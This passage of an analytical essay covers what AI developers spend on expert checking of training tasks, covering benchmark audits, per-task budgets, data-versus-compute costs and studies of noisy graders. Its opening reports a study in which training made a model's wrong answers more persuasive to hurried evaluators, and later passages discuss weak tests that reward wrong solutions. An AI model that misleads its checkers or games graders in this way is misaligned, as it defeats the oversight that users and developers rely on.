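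The students spent slightly longer on each program after the training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In a second task, 35 evaluators hired through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. Their approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% under another. Under the first reward model, 58.5% of the evaluators' verdicts on all answers, right and wrong, were mistaken, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. The formula can't explain this because it allows for checkers who miss a flaw but not for checkers who are persuaded into a wrong verdict.

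The programming result has two possible explanations, with opposite consequences for a checking budget. The flaws may have become slower to find. Fitting the formula to the students' times gives a τ of about 7 minutes before training and 13 minutes after, so under this explanation about 15 minutes per program would restore the old depth. Alternatively, more of the flaws may have been of kinds the students didn't test for. Wen and colleagues had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because students tended to write tests like those, and some wrong programs later passed every test a student wrote. Spending more time writing the same sort of test would not have exposed them.

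The experiment cannot settle the matter because it used one time limit per task and did not compare evaluators of different skill. Its 7-billion-parameter models are also far out of date now. The percentages date from 2024, but the mechanism is still a concern for any developer that trains on hurried judgments.

Patent offices provide a better test of the effect of time itself. American patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, and promotion reduces the hours they get. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014), Frakes and Wasserman found that after these promotions examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and that the additional patents were of below-average quality. In particular, examiners made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare. The formula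 also predicts that a shortage of time most reduces the detection of flaws that are slow to find. Promotion may change more than an examiner's hours, so some of the effect could have another cause.

The shorter time limits at data vendors should have a similar effect. The retail specialist's allowance fell from eight hours to three and a half. She probably did not spend all of it on checking, but if she had, her depth would have fallen from 98% to 83% for two-hour flaws and from 33% to 16% for twenty-hour flaws.

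Reviewers who expect few errors can check less, even without a time limit. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may react less sharply than an AI reviewer with explicit instructions about costs. Still, a project manager who tells physicians that the model is nearly always right should expect them to check less.

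### Benchmarks that passed their first check

Benchmarks, the fixed problem sets developers use to measure models, are good evidence on shallow checking because outsiders and developers later audited several of them. A benchmark problem has the same parts as a training task, and experts usually approved it before release.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each to solve. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem. Epoch AI then gave a random subsample a second review and found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version in June, after human review. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed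 ones, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the share of problems with errors as 42%.

The early figure came from a random sample, so selection can't explain why it was so low. If 42% of the sampled problems were in fact flawed, the second reviews caught only about 12% of the flawed ones. That is a rough estimate, because the set changed between the two checks and Epoch AI may have counted smaller errors in the later one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, gives the general arithmetic. If V outputs each have a probability p of containing an error, and checks catch a share d of the errors (their depth), an institution sees Vpd errors and misses Vp(1 − d). A low error count alone therefore can't show whether the work was good or the checking was poor.

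SWE-bench Verified had more checkers per problem. It consists of real bugs and requests from open-source software, with tests to grade each solution. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, then kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 of those 500. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team confirmed every issue. At least 59.4% of the 138 had material faults in the tests or the description. For example, one problem's tests required a function called get_annotation, but that name doesn't appear in the description.

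OpenAI picked the 138 problems because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems were found faulty, which puts the overall rate at 16% or more. The selection also favours tests that reject correct solutions. Tests so weak that wrong solutions pass would mostly be among the problems that o3 solved, which nobody re-examined. For a developer using such tests as a grader, the weak ones are arguably more dangerous, because they reward wrong solutions.

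OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement and then audited it too. An automatic filter checked all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, and only those received a deep review. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision on each task, identified 200 broken tasks. A separate review by five engineers per task identified 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports these counts as 27.4% and 34.1% of the benchmark, treating the 445 unflagged tasks as sound.

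The two groups of reviewers disagreed most about weak tests. Engineers chose them as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-led review in only 4.1%. The engineers may have missed fewer of these faults, or they may have been stricter. There is no answer key for the audit itself to show which is true. The benchmark scores give some independent reason to believe that models can pass broken tasks. The best models score 80.3%, so if 30% of tasks are broken, they must be passing at least a third of the broken ones.

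Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions across academic subjects, were to spend no more than five minutes checking the reasoning behind each answer, Ríos (2025) reports. Five minutes costs about $14 at the working price and would find only 4% of flaws that take an average of two hours to find. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the rules did not require a full check of accuracy.

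The research organisation FutureHouse audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with a literature-searching AI agent and human experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The error rate does not apply to the exam's mathematics, physics or humanities questions, which the audit did not cover. The rate is also disputed, and Scale AI, which helped create the exam, later did its own check and arrived at 18%.

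The organisers' selection rule added to the problem of short reviews. They accepted a question only if leading models got it wrong, and a question with a wrong official answer passes that filter easily because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong official answers and the models solve 80% of the sound ones. Of every 100 submissions, 19 sound questions and all five bad ones pass, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21% before any reviewer sees the set. The same thing happens when developers look for training tasks that their models still fail, and the experts who check those tasks need more than five minutes per task.

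## How many hours a training run can afford per example

Whether experts can spend more than five minutes on each task depends on three quantities. If B is the developer's budget for expert work, p is the price of an hour and N is the number of examples, the hours available for each example are

h = B / (N × p).

At the working price of $170 an hour, an illustrative budget of $100 million buys about 588,000 hours, or some 290 full-time work years. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* gives a public count that can serve as N: about 140,000 reinforcement-learning samples for MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model by the Chinese company MiniMax. With that many tasks, each gets 4.2 hours and costs $714, within the $200–2,000 that Barber and Denain heard from people who build and buy such tasks.

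Frontier developers don't publish their task counts, rollout counts or budgets for expert work. This example pairs a large developer's budget with the task count of a run that used only about $500,000 of compute. A frontier developer may well train on far more tasks.

### Four hours or four minutes

The search formula predicts that an expert who spent all 4.2 hours checking would find 88% of two-hour flaws and 19% of twenty-hour flaws. But the same money also has to pay for writing the task, the reference answer and the rubric. If a quarter of it is left for verification (again an illustration), the expert could check for about an hour and would find 41% of the two-hour flaws and 5% of the twenty-hour flaws.

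If each rollout counts as an example, the budget allows much less time per example. With 64 rollouts per task, the run produces about nine million attempts, which leaves about four minutes for each. With 128 rollouts per task, it leaves about two minutes, and going through the tasks a second time halves the time again. In four minutes, a physician could read an answer to the bicarbonate question and compare its dose with the reference, but would have only about a 3% chance of catching a flaw that takes two hours on average to find.

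At the 109 minutes per grading that OpenAI recorded for professional work in GDPval, $100 million pays for about 324,000 gradings, which is just over two per task or one for every 28 rollouts. A blind solve of every task would exceed that budget. It would cost about $160 million if each took the 404 minutes that professionals needed on GDPval.

So this developer can afford to have an expert carefully review every task, but has to use a grader for nearly all the rollouts.

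### Which input matters most

Doubling the price, doubling the number of tasks or halving the budget would each halve h, but some inputs might plausibly vary more widely than others. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at a budget of $100 million, a price of $170 and 140,000 tasks. The ranges for budget, task count and share spent on checking are illustrative.

| Input | Range | Time per example | Highest divided by lowest |
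|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $123 to $208 | 5.8 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| Share of budget spent on checking | 25% to 100% | 1.1 to 4.2 hours | 4 |
| Budget | $10 million to $1 billion | 25 minutes to 42 hours | 100 |
| Number of tasks | 10,000 to 1 million | 59 hours to 35 minutes | 100 |
| Meaning of "example" | A task, or one of its 128 rollouts | 4.2 hours to 2 minutes | 128 |

The hourly price has the most public information of any input, but it matters least. Negotiating 10% off the price adds about 28 minutes of expert time per task, while dropping half the tasks adds more than four hours to each of the rest.

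A developer can also get more expert hours per task by letting competitors train on the same tasks. Two founders of companies that build training environments told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. At that ratio, if our $100 million was the price of exclusive tasks, the same money could buy 17 to 21 hours of expert work in each non-exclusive task. The developer would lose any advantage from having tasks its competitors lack.

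### Did human data cost more than computing in 2024?

A budget of $100 million is 200 times MiniMax's $500,000 of computing. Zhu and Kang argue that this is normal, and that human data already costs more than the computing used to train on it. They added up the estimated 2024 revenues of major data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. The total was about 3.1 times the reported computing costs of training leading models released that year, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 2.

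The two totals cover different things. Vendor revenue includes all work for all customers, whether or not it went into one of those models. Google buys from Surge, for example, but Zhu and Kang name none of Google's models. The computing total covers only the marginal cost of computing for each model's final training run. Zhu and Kang say in their footnotes that it leaves out the data centres and the research before the run.

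OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, according to TechSpot, about nine times the roughly $870 million Scale AI took in from all its customers. The OpenAI figure includes salaries as well as computing, but it shows how much spending a count of final training runs can miss. Experts' work also goes into experiments, evaluations and models that are never released. A fair comparison would either include the computing for all of these or exclude the expert data used for them.

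Vendor revenue also leaves out work that developers do themselves, which is an error in the other direction. One founder told Barber and Denain of "substantially more in-housing" recently, as AI developers build their own data teams to avoid vendors' margins and keep their training priorities confidential. This in-house work would have to be very large to offset the missing computing.

Zhu and Kang's growth figures are less reliable. They calculate that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024 while computing costs grew 1.3-fold, and they attribute most of the growth in labelling costs to Mercor, whose annualized revenue reportedly rose from $1 million to $100 million. But that rise added only $99 million, far less than Scale AI's revenue alone, so Mercor can't account for most of an 88-fold rise in the industry's total. The 88-fold figure may be some kind of average of individual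 companies' growth rates. Zhu and Kang don't expect such rates to continue.

### The assumed $100 label

Zhu and Kang also discuss two individual models, which avoids the problem of mismatched totals. For MiniMax-M1, they assume that a human label would cost $100, so labeling the 140,000 samples would cost $14 million, or 28 times the computing cost. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used $360 of computing. They estimate that its 600 annotations cost about $60,000, also $100 each, or 167 times the computing cost.

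At the working price, $100 pays for 35 minutes of an expert's time. That's a plausible allowance for a short problem, though a check of that length would find only about a quarter of two-hour flaws. Zhu and Kang point out that even if the true cost were a tenth as much, data would still cost about 3 times as much as computing for MiniMax-M1 and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL. Data and computing would cost the same at $3.57 per label for MiniMax-M1 (76 seconds of expert time) and at 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL (13 seconds). No expert could do useful work that fast, so the conclusion that data costs more than computing seems safe if experts did label the data.

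Zhu and Kang's $14 million estimate is what the data would have cost if people had labelled it, "as opposed to being distilled from another model". That assumption is the estimate's weak point. MiniMax has not disclosed what it spent on labelling, and it describes its data as carefully selected, which is compatible with using existing problems and answers. The $14 million is the cost of replacing the data with new human work, and MiniMax may have paid only a small part of that.

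Both runs were also small by frontier standards. A ratio of 28 at $500,000 of computing would hold for a developer that spends billions only if its need for human data grew as fast as its spending on computing.

### The comparison in 2026

Computing figures are now better, largely because Anthropic published a prospectus for its stock-market listing. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. Doubling that gives $11.9 billion for a year, which is probably too low, since Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's total computing bill at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

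OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, according to The Decoder. Barber and Denain cite an earlier projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court that the company's computing for all purposes would cost $50 billion this year, according to Quartz (2026).

In *A Stargate for Data*, the AI researcher Will DePue estimates that human data vendors together take in roughly $7 billion a year. He doesn't explain how he arrived at this figure, but it is in line with the combined run rate of Mercor, Handshake and Surge, which is about $5 billion.

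| Computing by OpenAI and Anthropic | Annual cost | Vendors' $7 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Training and research, using OpenAI's $32 billion plan | $43.9 billion | 16% |
| Training and research, using the earlier $19 billion projection | $30.9 billion | 23% |
| All computing, including serving customers | $67.9 billion | 10% |

In 2024, Zhu and Kang put data costs at three times computing costs. In the figures here, data costs are less than a quarter of computing costs, even though the data figure still covers every customer and the computing figure covers only two developers. Including Google, Meta and xAI in the computing figure would lower the ratio further.

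Most of the reversal probably comes from counting all training and research instead of only final runs. Vendors' revenue would still exceed the two developers' spending on final runs if those runs made up less than 16% of that $43.9 billion, and at about 5% the ratio would match Zhu and Kang's 3.1. Neither developer publishes the split. Total research computing is the more useful comparison for a developer deciding how to divide a year's budget, because a year of expert work supports all of that research.

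### What developers spend on human data

No frontier developer reports its spending on human data separately, so the best evidence is a few leaks and upper limits drawn from company accounts. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement-learning environments over the following year. An *environment* is the setting in which a model attempts a task, such as a code repository or a copy of a website. Individual contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter.

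A billion dollars would pay for 5.9 million expert hours, but much of it wouldn't go to experts. Developers also pay engineers to build the software, and one interviewee mentioned a price of around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. This part of the market is growing. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a Scale AI executive said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. The share of vendor spending that goes to verification may therefore fall even if total spending rises.

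Anthropic's accounts limit how much it can have spent. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports first-half revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so operating costs were about $17 billion. Subtracting computing leaves $8 billion. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) puts sales, marketing and partnerships at $3.17 billion, which leaves about $4.9 billion. The remainder could be as high as $5.5 billion, because the marketing figure may include up to $640 million of computing for free users, which would then have been subtracted twice.

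That remainder has to cover researchers' salaries, offices and lawyers as well as human data. Even if Anthropic had spent all of it on experts, it would have spent less on them than the $5.93 billion or more it spent on computing for training, research and internal use. That comparison doesn't depend on estimates of vendor revenue. If the company did spend $1 billion a year on environments, half a year's spending would be about 8% of the computing total.

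The same subtraction for 2025 gives a looser limit. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) puts the company's total operating expenses at $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure, which leaves $5.3 billion for everything else. According to TechSpot, OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, of which $10.59 billion was paid to Microsoft. The other $8.6 billion includes staff and possibly other suppliers of computing, so it is a poor guide to spending on human data.

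PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives a more direct figure for OpenAI, describing an internal forecast of $500 million "this year" for acquiring training data. It isn't clear which year that means, and the figure may include licences from publishers. But $500 million would be less than 2% of the $32 billion OpenAI plans to spend on training in 2026, and OpenAI reportedly expected its data costs to fall.

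Chinese developers also buy from American vendors. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with these vendors. That would be about 7% of DePue's $7 billion, which is another reason not to attribute the whole industry's revenue to a few American companies.

### What the writers of training text are owed

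*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates a much larger cost, sometimes cited in this debate, for paying people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. Most of that text is for the first stage of training, and developers have largely collected it from the internet without paying its writers.

The estimate is deliberately low. It assumes that writers produce 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, which works out at about $2.14 per thousand words. At this rate, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, while its 15th edition actually cost $32 million to produce. The paper notes that it took considerably longer to write than the roughly two hours it would have taken at 30 words a minute.

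Paying people $3.85 an hour to write the training text would cost at least ten times as much as the training itself for every model Kandpal and Raffel studied. The ratio is 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. Several recent datasets would each cost more than $10 billion, enough to pay for about 2.6 billion hours of typing, or 1.3 million work years. Of the ten companies they compared, eight would owe more than a tenth of their annual revenue for a single dataset, and three would owe more than all of it.

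The "should" in Kandpal and Raffel's title is a moral one. They claim that developers ought to compensate the people whose writing they use to build commercial products. That claim can be right even if developers never pay, and low spending on data doesn't refute it, because low spending is what Kandpal and Raffel object to.

Kandpal and Raffel discuss the main objection to paying for training text. A software engineer who reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, speeds up the company's product and gets a promotion doesn't owe the blogger a share of the raise. If a model learns from text in the same way, its developer may owe nothing either. American courts are considering a legal version of this argument, that training is a transformative "fair use" of copyrighted work. Kandpal and Raffel also acknowledge that compulsory payment could leave only the richest companies able to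 train large models, and suggest royalties as a way to spread out the cost.

Replacement cost is also an odd measure of what a developer owes, because the text already exists, its writers mostly produced it for other reasons, and many developers can use the same page. If ten companies train on one blog post, it's unclear whether each owes the full cost of writing it or a tenth. Replacement cost is better understood as the most a developer would pay voluntarily, since it could commission new text for that price.

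This argument is not a prediction of what developers will spend. They would pay only if courts or legislatures required it or the free supply ran out.

### A forecast of $100 billion a year

DePue forecasts that AI developers will spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. He argues that models improve as developers increase both computing and data, but only about 300 trillion tokens (word fragments) of useful public text exist, and hard tasks for reinforcement learning are also running short. He expects the free supply to run out, so developers will have to license private records or pay experts to produce new material. Since data matters as much as computing, he expects them to spend a significant fraction of their computing budgets on it.

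The last step is the weakest, because how much a buyer spends on something depends on its price and the available substitutes as well as its importance. In DePue's own history, for example, internet text was essential to the early models and cost almost nothing.

He calls growth of more than tenfold by 2030 "quite reasonable", but going from $7 billion to $100 billion takes a fourteenfold increase, which means nearly doubling every year for four years. Vendors have recently grown faster than that, so the forecast isn't absurd. Even at $100 billion, data wouldn't be the larger expense. OpenAI alone expects to spend nearly $440 billion on training through 2030, according to The Decoder. Subtracting its planned spending for 2026 and 2027 leaves roughly $110 billion a year for 2028 through 2030.

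Readers of DePue's essay raised other objections. One reader expects that companies with valuable private data won't let AI developers keep it, and suggests models that learn on the job inside a customer's systems. Another points out that a fruit fly learns to avoid an odour after a single shock, so the need for enormous datasets may be a fault of current methods. DePue accepts that more efficient methods could arrive but thinks progress on them is slow and unpredictable. He adds that no method can learn from knowledge nobody has recorded.

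Andrew Ho, who recently left OpenAI, similarly forecasts more than $100 billion in spending on training data in the years ahead, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. Ho argues that most work depends heavily on context and is hard to turn into tasks that can be graded automatically. He is starting a business that sells datasets, so he has a financial interest in the forecast.

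Both forecasts cover far more than expert hours, including licences and private archives. But even a tenth of $100 billion, spent on experts at the working price, would buy 59 million hours a year, about twice the roughly 29 million that the current revenue of Mercor, Handshake and Surge would buy.

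## Whether spending on checking should rise with spending on computing

DePue expects spending on data to follow spending on computing. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) apply the same idea to a single task in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They argue that a developer that will spend thousands of dollars on computing for a task shouldn't economise on the task itself. The three run Mechanize, which builds and sells reinforcement-learning tasks, so they stand to gain if developers agree.

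### The case against the $100 task

In August 2025, a model working on a SWE-bench Verified problem produced a rollout, or transcript, of about 20,000 tokens. Erdil and colleagues put the average for frontier training tasks at about 100,000 tokens and expected it to reach 500,000 within a year, because rollouts were growing fivefold a year. They priced these tokens at $15 per million, the rate customers then paid for output from xAI's Grok 4, so a 500,000-token rollout would cost $7.50.

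Erdil and colleagues assume 64 rollouts per task, so computing for one training run costs $480 per task. Developers also reuse tasks across several research and production runs. Five runs, which Erdil and colleagues consider a conservative number, bring the total to $2,400 per task.

Erdil and colleagues treat data and computing as *complements*, inputs that are each worth more when there is more of the other. They compare using a $100 task to putting cheap tires on a Ferrari. They expected developers to raise spending on both inputs in proportion, and to pay a few thousand dollars per task by about August 2026. Even with the shorter rollouts of 2025, the same arithmetic gives $480, and they thought it inefficient to pay much less than $500.

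At the working price, $2,400 buys about 14 expert hours and $100 buys 35 minutes. If experts spent all that time checking, the search formula predicts that in 14 hours they would find nearly every two-hour flaw and half the twenty-hour flaws. In 35 minutes they would find 25% of the two-hour flaws and 3% of the twenty-hour flaws.

### How much computing a task uses

Erdil and colleagues use a list price because a developer that trains on its chips gives up the chance to sell their output. That is the right measure if customers would buy the extra output at full price; otherwise, the cost of running the chips is better. In the discussion of his essay *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks the list price could easily be three times the running cost. That would bring the figure down to $800 per task, which buys less than five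 expert hours.

Greenblatt also expects the average rollout to be shorter. He estimated that a hard software task would take 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 in total. A commenter replied that 500,000 tokens isn't especially long for such tasks, which often use millions. Greenblatt answered that developers also train on many smaller tasks, and that the markup explains a fair part of the gap for the hardest ones.

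A reader of the essay on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research thought Greenblatt's figure was ten to a hundred times too low. The reader multiplied 100 training steps by 100 rollouts to get 10,000. But a training step usually covers many tasks, so 10,000 looks like a count for a whole run.

Developers can partly choose the number of rollouts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 5 and 64 rollouts per problem on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and both settings reached similar peak performance. The model learned more from each problem with 64 rollouts, but 5 gave better results per unit of computing early in training. A developer with a few expensive tasks therefore has reason to run many rollouts on each, while one with plenty of cheap tasks can run fewer. This makes Mechanize's argument somewhat circular, because the computing spent on a task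 depends on what the task cost.

According to the *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), however, the best number of rollouts per problem rises with the computing budget and then levels off. The point where it levels off depends on the model, the problem set and the size of that set.

The evidence on reuse is mixed. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that developers buy replicas of websites once, for about $20,000 each, and reuse them for future models. But one replica can hold hundreds of tasks, and the tasks may stop being useful before the replica does. Barber and Denain heard that a developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Jerry Wu, whose company Halluminate sells simulated financial work, told Inc. Russia that environments must roughly double in complexity every six to eight months to keep improving frontier models.

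Repeating problems within a run also takes more computing. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that moderate repetition of mathematics problems works well when new ones are scarce. Under Mechanize's assumptions, each extra pass would add another $480 in computing costs.

| Assumption changed | Computing per task | Expert hours for the same money |
|---|---|---|
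| None | $2,400 | 14 |
| Computing costs a third of the list price | $800 | 4.7 |
| Two training runs instead of five | $960 | 5.6 |
| Rollouts of 100,000 tokens | $480 | 2.8 |
| 5 rollouts instead of 64 | $188 | 1.1 |
| Greenblatt's estimate for a hard software task | $10–1,000 | 4 minutes to 5.9 hours |

The $2,400 figure is plausible for long software tasks that a developer reuses across several models, but it is probably much too high as an average over everything a developer trains on.

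### What developers pay per task

Greenblatt agreed with the direction of Mechanize's forecast but thought it was too high by "maybe 10x or more" for the average environment. He pointed to the lower cost of computing, and added that a developer can order more computing from an established industry but can't quickly order ten times as many good environments. He expected developers to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on the computing for reinforcement learning.

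People in the industry described the same difficulty to Barber and Denain, who held calls with nine and got written answers from nine more. One founder said finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. Another said the only thing holding back revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality.

These interviews took place around the start of 2026, roughly halfway to Mechanize's deadline. Tasks usually cost $200–2,000 each, and the rare $20,000 tasks involved especially complex software engineering. Mechanize's "few thousand dollars" is above the usual range, while a tenth of that, a few hundred dollars, is near the bottom of it.

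The average training task must cost less than one built by hand, because developers also generate tasks automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and kept 21,336 as tasks. It used an AI model to write the installation instructions and the projects' own tests for grading. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. Erdil and colleagues had predicted that developers would move away from procedurally generated tasks, but developers were still producing tasks automatically at large scale, at least in code.

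Prices may have risen since. Halluminate's annualised revenue passed $50 million with nine employees, according to Inc. Russia, and Wu says four of the five large American developers of closed models are paying customers. In one of its test tasks, the model must revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and the minutes of four meetings. This is the kind of elaborate work Erdil and colleagues expected. If prices rose as fast as Wu says complexity must, a task that cost $1,000 in January would cost $2,200–2,800 nine months later, and the forecast would be about right. But Wu sells environments, and he was talking about complexity, not prices. Kourabi and Patel also think Anthropic is encouraging many vendors to compete to lower prices.

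### Complements, substitutes and equal spending

Even if a task does use $2,400 of computing, it doesn't follow that the developer should pay $2,400 for it. A simple production function shows why. Let C be the computing spent on a task, H the money spent on expert work for it, and Y the resulting improvement in the model, in arbitrary units. Suppose that

Y = Cᵃ × Hᵇ, with a + b = 1.

The two inputs are complements here, since an extra dollar of expert work adds more when C is larger. The last dollar of computing adds aY/C and the last dollar of expert work adds bY/H. The best split makes these equal, so H/C = b/a. Spending on experts should therefore rise in proportion to spending on computing, but the two amounts should be equal only if a and b are equal.

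The table divides $2,500 between the two inputs in three ways. Only comparisons within a row mean anything, and all the functions are illustrations.

| Production function | $100 experts, $2,400 computing | $250 experts, $2,250 computing | $1,250 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller of C and H | 100 | 250 | 1,250 |
| C^0.5 × H^0.5 | 490 | 750 | 1,250 |
| C^0.9 × H^0.1 | 1,747 | 1,806 | 1,250 |
| C + H | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

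The Ferrari comparison fits the first row, where any money spent on one input beyond the amount spent on the other is wasted. In the last row the inputs are perfect substitutes, so the split makes no difference. The third row is a problem for Mechanize's argument because the inputs are still complements, yet the $100 task achieves 97% of the best possible result and equal spending achieves only 69%. Complementarity alone therefore can't show that a $100 task is a false economy. The result must also depend heavily on expert work.

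Greenblatt expects a ratio of one to ten, which is close to the third row's one to nine. The $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments would be about 8% of its spending on computing for training and research. Developers may be underspending because good tasks are hard to get, so neither figure shows what the ratio should be.

### Whether more computing makes up for grading errors

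If grading and computing were perfect complements, no amount of computing would compensate for a bad grader. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested this on GSM8K with 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. GSM8K problems have known answers, so they could start with a correct grader and add errors at random. They made the grader reject 0% to 50% of correct answers and accept 0% to 50% of wrong ones, in steps of ten points. They combined each pair of error rates with 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per problem, for 108 training runs per model. The final tests always used the correct grader.

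In a curve fitted to the larger model's results, each doubling of rollouts adds 3.4 percentage points of accuracy. False-positive and false-negative rates of 40% in grading lower accuracy by about 18 points. If the curve continued, a developer would need about 36 times as many rollouts to recover those points, but accuracy would probably stop improving before then. Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that grading quality and computing aren't interchangeable.

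Their appendix supports a milder conclusion, that more computing can substitute for a more accurate grader, though at a high price. When they widened the range to between 4 and 64 rollouts, the larger model did better with 64 rollouts and a grader that was wrong 30% of the time than with 4 rollouts and no errors. At Mechanize's $7.50 per rollout, the extra 60 rollouts would cost $450 per task in each run, the price of 2.6 expert hours. Experts would be cheaper if they could fix the grader in less time than that. The amount of computing needed to offset grading errors could be very different for frontier tasks.

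The experiment was meant to test a theory from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*. They define J as the share of correct answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one with 30% errors in both directions has a J of 0.4. If w is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, then in their model w changes at the rate

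dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, w keeps falling towards zero, so errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues don't refute this, because the theory describes unlimited training and they stopped after one pass through the problems. They also used a small penalty that kept the model close to its starting point. With such a penalty, the theory predicts that training settles at a level that depends on J, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty graders. Developers have deadlines and often use such a penalty, so in practice a slower rate can still mean a worse model.

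Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), who work at Handshake's AI business, got more encouraging results in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems. With verifier error rates of up to 20%, the model's average score stayed within one point of the score from error-free training, although the uncertainty at 20% allows a loss of nearly three points.

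Their errors were unusually mild because each one inverted the rewards for all rollouts of a problem together. If that happens to a fifth of these groups, the training signal still points the right way on average, at 60% of its strength. Inverting the rewards of individual rollouts did more damage at a rate of only 10%, reducing the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. When an AI model predicted the test results instead of a computer running the tests, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each of these two results comes from a single run, but the setup is closer to how AI models grade medical or legal answers.

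### Rejecting correct answers or accepting wrong ones

Mitsuhashi and colleagues report that rejecting correct answers did more harm than accepting wrong ones, and recommend that developers reduce wrongful rejections first. Their fitted curves support this only weakly. For the larger model, rejecting 30% of correct answers is less than a point worse than accepting 30% of wrong ones. Oddly, both are about eight points better than no errors, which may well be noise or a poor fit, since each setting was run only once. For the smaller model, wrongful acceptance does more harm, lowering the score by six points, compared with two for wrongful rejection.

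Rad and colleagues' experiments on code also suggest the opposite. Gupta and Joshi compare two graders from those experiments, both with a J of 0.3. The model solved 16.0% of problems when most of the grader's errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6% when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8% with a correct grader.

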